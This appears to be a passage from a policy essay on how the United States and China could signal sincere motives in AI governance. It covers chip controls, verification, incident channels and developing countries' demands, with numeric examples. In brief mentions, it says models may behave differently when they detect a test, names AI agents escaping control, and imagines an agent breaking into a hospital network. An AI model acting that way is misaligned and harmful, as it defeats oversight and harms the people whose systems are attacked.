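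The Eisenhower administration thus believed the cut was real without believing that Soviet aims had changed. Khrushchev was reducing forces he considered out of date while building up the weapons Americans feared most. A leading AI state could make the same mistake by accepting a cap on training after its main advantage had moved to running models. Sceptical states would notice that it had kept that advantage.

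Gorbachev's concessions were more varied than Khrushchev's cut, and several addressed specific Western complaints. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more missiles than the United States did and let inspectors check the result. Any of these features may have helped, but they all became stronger between 1985 and 1989, so this sequence alone can't show how much each contributed. Verification may itself have been partly a result of trust, because Gorbachev was more likely to accept American inspectors at Soviet missile bases once he had some confidence in Reagan.

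Repeated signals seem to have been necessary, at least for this audience. Bowen quotes the political scientist William Wohlforth, who was struck by "how many unprecedented signals and gestures were needed" to reduce American doubts. Motivated sceptics who treat each concession as weak evidence would probably respond in roughly this way.

Gorbachev's domestic reforms pointed the same way. He freed dissidents, allowed more open debate and let more Soviet Jews emigrate. The United States couldn't exploit these reforms as easily as arms cuts, so he could make large ones without endangering Soviet security. A leading AI state that regulates its labs for the sake of its own citizens has some of the same freedom, as long as the rules don't slow the labs down much.

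The Soviet economy was in serious trouble. Before the December 1987 summit, Reagan's national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, said that "the Soviets need more from us than we need from them". A leader who can no longer afford his army may cut it whatever his aims, so Gorbachev's concessions were weaker evidence of good intentions than their size suggested. The economic trouble also gave Bush a reason to wait, since the Soviet Union might return to its old policies once it recovered.

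With AI, the state making the concessions would be the stronger one, so few people would attribute them to economic weakness. But if the sceptical state trusted the wrong government, it would have less protection than the United States had in 1988. Wohlforth also noted how few signals the Americans had to send to reassure Gorbachev. Gorbachev needed lower military spending to rescue his economic reforms, which probably made him readier to trust Washington. A Chinese leader who expects AI to make his country richer has no such reason to trust the Americans.

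## Which sceptical states could be persuaded, and by what?

Gorbachev changed Western minds partly because several of his concessions answered complaints Western officials had made about tanks, missiles and inspections. A government that wants others to accept AI limits could likewise start with the worries each sceptical state has voiced. Chinese scholars mostly complain about who writes the rules and who gets the chips. Governments without a frontier developer talk more about access and a say in decisions, while American allies fear that Washington will cut them off or favour its own companies.

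### What Chinese scholars ask for

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains the Chinese complaint more fully than the foreign ministry has. Dong accepts that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks. But American companies build the models, American institutions write most of the standards, and outsiders often can't tell who decided that a model was safe. Dong thinks that access to Anthropic's Mythos depended more on geopolitical camps than on safety records. Dong also thinks that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy and give export controls "a respectable name".

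Dong wants proof that doesn't depend on goodwill. Before a model's release, third parties would run repeatable tests of whether it could write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people. After release, the system would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did.

Such a record can work by giving each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on all the entries before it. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body every day, it can't later rewrite an old entry without changing every fingerprint that followed. The company could still leave something out, so inspectors would need other ways to check that the record was complete.

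Dong also mentions cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. A company could publish a fingerprint of its weights and then prove mathematically that the model with this fingerprint produced a particular answer. These proofs take a lot of computation. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported producing one in under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. A model with two trillion parameters is about 150 times as large, so for now the method probably suits spot checks better than constant monitoring.

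Joint testing could require a protectionist United States to give up a good deal. If tests that both countries had designed found a Chinese model safe, Washington would lose its best argument for keeping that model out of foreign markets. A safety-motivated government would mind this much less, though it might worry about teaching Chinese labs how to pass the tests. Washington would lose the argument only if it accepted the results, so agreeing merely to discuss tests would show little. METR's work inside Anthropic, which began two months after Dong's article, meets part of the complaint about opaque assessments, although METR is American and was chosen by Anthropic.

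Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked think tank, asks for less. He wants the two countries to agree on common terms for AI risks and on graded levels of response, and he wants American companies to disclose their risks first. Common terms would be useful, but any government could accept them. Disclosure is a bigger sacrifice, because it embarrasses the company and may show rivals where its systems are weak. An American official could fairly suspect that Beijing mainly wanted the information. A promise by Chinese labs to publish similar reports within a few months would ease that suspicion.

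*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that the companies calling for a slowdown are still accelerating in computing power and new models. If that is the objection, a visible slowdown should count in the companies' favour. But Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the same newspaper two days earlier, cites Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. Anyone who holds that view would not treat the outcome of the debate as evidence about American motives.

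China might not want limits on training even if it believed the United States was sincere. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Chinese AI experts want to keep innovating while improving safety. Evidence of good motives may therefore help more in reaching agreements on testing and incident reports than in reaching agreements to limit training.

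### Chip controls alongside other signals

Washington tightened its chip controls on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who called the meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change America's decision to compete with China.

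New chip controls can cancel out the reassurance from a costly safety measure. Suppose such a measure has raised a sceptical state's belief in American sincerity from 0.3 to 0.6, and Washington then tightens chip controls. If the state thinks a protectionist government is twice as likely as a sincere one to tighten them, its belief falls to about 0.43. If it thinks a protectionist government is 3.5 times as likely to, its belief returns to 0.3. If it thinks a sincere government that feared the Chinese army would be just as likely to tighten them, its belief stays at 0.6. American and Chinese observers may disagree about these likelihoods even if they agree about everything else.

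American officials tend to see easing the chip controls as a concession. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that keeping American labs ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On this view, more chips for China would add to the danger, so Washington should allow them only in exchange for something valuable. This view is partly right, because a government motivated by safety does have reason to withhold chips.

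Easing the controls might not show good faith anyway, because selling chips is profitable. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, and Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for it. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump suggested Nvidia could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. A protectionist government would like that schedule, since American companies would earn money from old chips and keep the new ones.

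Washington could reveal more about its motives by saying what would end the controls. Suppose it promised to lift them once inspectors confirmed that Chinese labs were staying under an agreed training cap. A protectionist government might lose 20 units if the controls ended, and a safety-motivated one only 4, because it worries less about chips that are under inspection. If both thought China had a 40 per cent chance of meeting the condition, their expected losses would be 8 and 1.6. If being believed were worth 5 to each, only the safety-motivated government would make the promise.

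If the condition had only a 5 per cent chance of being met, the expected losses would be 1 and 0.2, and both governments would make the promise, so Beijing should ask whether it could realistically satisfy the terms. A sincere government that also feared Chinese military power might put its loss at 15. With a 40 per cent chance of the condition being met, its expected loss would be 6, and it would refuse. Congress is another obstacle. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats were signalling a push for stricter chip controls once the new Congress met in January.

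### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The main official talks on AI between the United States and China grew out of their trade negotiations. In May 2026, during a summit in Beijing, Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) quotes him saying that the United States could have this conversation because "we are in the lead". He was describing talks that the leading state could hold without much sacrifice, and a protectionist government could hold them just as easily.

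Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first US-China dialogue on AI in New York in September, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to continue the talks and create a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the next meeting would take place by November.

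The two governments describe the arrangement differently. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A Chinese spokesman calls it an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and says the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The American side also called the November talks the first, but Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the first talks had already happened.

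Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to compare testing methods and ways of keeping humans in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. According to Yeni Şafak, he had earlier suggested discussing AI agents that escape control and how to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from gaining cyber or biological weapons.

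Neither government has published a procedure for the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report such incidents at home. They would then need a common threshold for alerting each other, and technical staff to send and receive the alerts. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would separate accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and would involve both leaders quickly if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons.

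The United States doesn't yet have the domestic half of this system, because Congress has not passed reporting duties, though a few states have. If an American lab's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the US government might learn about it no sooner than the press. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

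The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced little in writing. China's foreign ministry recorded Xi's call to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

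That agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention limits on military systems, and asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in November 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

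The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) said the two governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Neither appears to have announced a result by 3 December, when Kanchwala described the dialogue's status as unclear.

| Step | Status in early December 2026 | What a protectionist United States would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | One round in September, no announced result from November | Officials' time |
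| Incident channel | Agreed in principle, no public procedure | Little, until it has to report failures by its own labs |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent | Little, unless it accepts Chinese test results |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Announced by Bessent, no public text | Little, because nobody can check it |

None of this is a costly signal so far. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who explained the chip controls, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He sees some value in dialogue, because each government could learn how the other understands the risks.

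The channel could become more informative through use. If an American lab lost control of a system and Washington promptly gave Beijing the details, Washington would be accepting embarrassment and exposing a weakness to a rival. The alert would also come close to the early disclosure that Liu wants. But even a protectionist government might send it if it needed Chinese help to stop the system, so Beijing would learn more from an alert about an incident that Washington could have kept quiet.

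### What states far behind ask for

Developing countries have also complained about motives. The Group of 77, their main bloc at the UN, met with China in Havana in September 2023 and rejected "technological monopolies" in its declaration. It added that countries that dominate information technology should not use it to contain the development of others.

But most of their requests are practical. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the global South, where computing power, skills, data and money are scarcest. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 covers risks but also heavily emphasises skills, data and infrastructure. At a summit in July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, asked for AI governance that was centred on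 the UN and met the needs of all countries. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned there against letting AI become the privilege of a few.

These governments don't reject safety. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, both without a vote. Since nobody opposed either resolution, their adoption is weak evidence of governments' priorities, and the sums governments ask for may be a better guide. An African summit in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a fund of $60 billion, twenty times the target for the UN's global fund.

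For such a country, whether the incumbent delivers may well matter more than its motive. Suppose the country would lose 2 by accepting a training cap, because it would give up the chance to build a frontier model. It would gain 1 from safer AI, and 5 if the promised computing power arrived. It thinks the chance of delivery is 60 per cent if the incumbent is sincere, because legislatures sometimes refuse to pay, and 40 per cent if the incumbent is protectionist.

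| What the incumbent does | Belief that it is sincere | Expected gain from accepting the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to deliver later | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Shows good faith, but still only promises | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Delivers half before the country signs | 0.3 | 2.65 |

In this example, doubling the country's belief in the incumbent's sincerity adds 0.3 to the value of the deal, while early delivery of half the computing power adds 1.35. The government of Kenya or Bangladesh could sensibly ask for servers first and leave others to judge American or Chinese motives.

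The incumbent's motive matters more if it can take back what it has delivered. A protectionist incumbent might cut off hosted access once local companies began to compete with its own, whereas equipment that the country owns would keep running for some years. A vote on later changes to the cap would also protect the country, whatever the incumbent wanted. Representation without a vote is much easier for the incumbent to grant, but also much easier for it to ignore.

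India would have more reason than most developing countries to ask whether a cap was meant to hold it back, because it has capable developers and a large market and could hope to compete with American and Chinese labs while an agreement was in force. Access to foreign models would not settle that question.

### Equal treatment for allies and middle powers

The chip rule of November 2026 gave several friendly countries a new reason to doubt that they would be treated equally. HeadTopics reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from its licensing requirement. A Malaysian company may therefore need a licence to import chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one.

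The security argument for the exemption is reasonable, since Washington can supervise and punish American companies more easily than foreign ones. But the exemption also helps American cloud companies win customers in those countries. Washington could show which motive matters more by exempting any operator that passed the same audit of its customers, wherever it was based. A government worried about Chinese access to chips would lose little by doing this, but one protecting American cloud companies would lose much of what it wanted.

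Dependable access could follow the same principle. Washington could promise that if it suspended a model for safety reasons, Americans would lose access too. It would then have to explain the decision to its own voters and companies, so it would probably not suspend a model lightly. A sincere government should be able to accept this in most cases, because a model that is too dangerous for a British hospital is usually too dangerous for an American one. The promise would need an exception for dangers that come from particular foreign users.

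These two promises might satisfy Japan or the Netherlands, which share many American fears about China and depend on American protection. West Germany and Japan were in a similar position when they accepted nuclear inspections. France may want more, because it has its own frontier developer, Mistral, and secure access to American models would not relieve its fear of dependence.

Several middle powers also want a part in making the rules. Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa all signed the September call for an institution that could set standards for frontier AI. If a leading AI state wrote the rules alone, offering these countries fair treatment under them would address only some of their concerns.

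### What would China's openness have to cost?

China, too, asks other countries to believe in its motives. It describes its approach to AI as open and inclusive, and wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. A country in second place gives up little by taking these positions. Suppose a Chinese lab loses $1 billion in sales by publishing its model's weights, while American rivals lose $10 billion because customers switch to the free model. Beijing would gain from encouraging this even if it cared nothing about inclusion. If Chinese labs led the market and stood to lose the $10 billion, continuing to publish would be much better evidence that China was sincere.

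Washington would probably want outsiders to check Chinese labs. Dong concedes that an open safety pledge, however sincere, offers Washington "scant reassurance" without external verification. China's existing safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was not designed to provide such verification. Several Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), in June of that year it mainly represented China abroad and did not seem set up to test frontier models itself.

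Singer and colleagues think that many of the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government may have backed the association largely to gain a place in international discussions. Some member institutions test models, though the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. Beijing could send a stronger signal by letting foreign evaluators repeat those tests inside a leading Chinese lab and publish the results. This would risk revealing commercial secrets and how well Chinese models censor politics, and Beijing might find the second risk harder to accept. Beijing could also send a stronger signal by reporting a serious Chinese incident through the new channel, because the government usually prefers to control such news.

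An inspection of Alibaba would be less useful to smaller states. They would learn more if China bound itself to keep supplying them after it had caught up with the United States. It could promise, for example, to publish the weights of each leading model within 18 months of release, unless an independent panel found the model dangerous. It could also promise members of its new AI organisation a binding say over any licence that Beijing refused them. Either promise would require a far greater sacrifice than the training courses it offers now.

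China's support for the UN would become a costly signal if the UN gained some authority over Chinese labs, which the UN's scientific panel lacks. If Beijing let a UN body choose which Chinese data centres to inspect, countries such as India, which has its own disputes with China, would have more reason to take China's statements about the UN seriously.

### Can verification replace trust?

Dong argues that states can cooperate without first rebuilding trust, contrary to the usual advice. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used seismic instruments, satellites and inspections so that neither had to rely solely on the other's good intentions. If inspectors can catch cheating early enough, even a protectionist state will comply, and other states don't need to know its motives.

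How soon inspectors must detect cheating depends on what a state would gain by cheating and lose by being caught. Suppose a state gains 4 units for every month of secret training above a cap, and loses 30 when the others find out and retaliate. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of catching it each month, detection takes five months on average. The state will have gained 20 by then, which is less than it loses, so it is better off not cheating. If the monthly chance is only 10 per cent, detection takes ten months on average, the gain rises to 40, and a protectionist state would cheat.

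AI may be harder to verify than missiles. Dong notes that models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. Checks therefore have to run continuously and be built on the assumption that states will try to evade them. Both sides would also need to design the checks together, which requires some cooperation before verification has produced any confidence.

Critics can reply that verification only shows whether states are obeying a rule, and the rule may be unfair. The ban on new training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP lets the leader keep its larger model, so perfect inspections would confirm that the entrant was staying behind. India made a similar complaint about the NPT.

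But a sceptical state can often judge whether a cap is fair without knowing anyone's motives. Chinese or Indian officials can work out from the text how it would affect their labs, and refuse it if they object. Motives matter more when the text doesn't settle a question, for example if researchers invent a training method that the cap doesn't cover, a test result is ambiguous, or the incumbent claims a national security exemption that nobody foresaw. Dong accepts that governments will keep arguing about where to draw red lines and whose test data to use. Regular votes that the incumbent could lose would make fewer of these decisions depend on its goodwill, but other states would still have to judge whether it would stay in the agreement after losing one.
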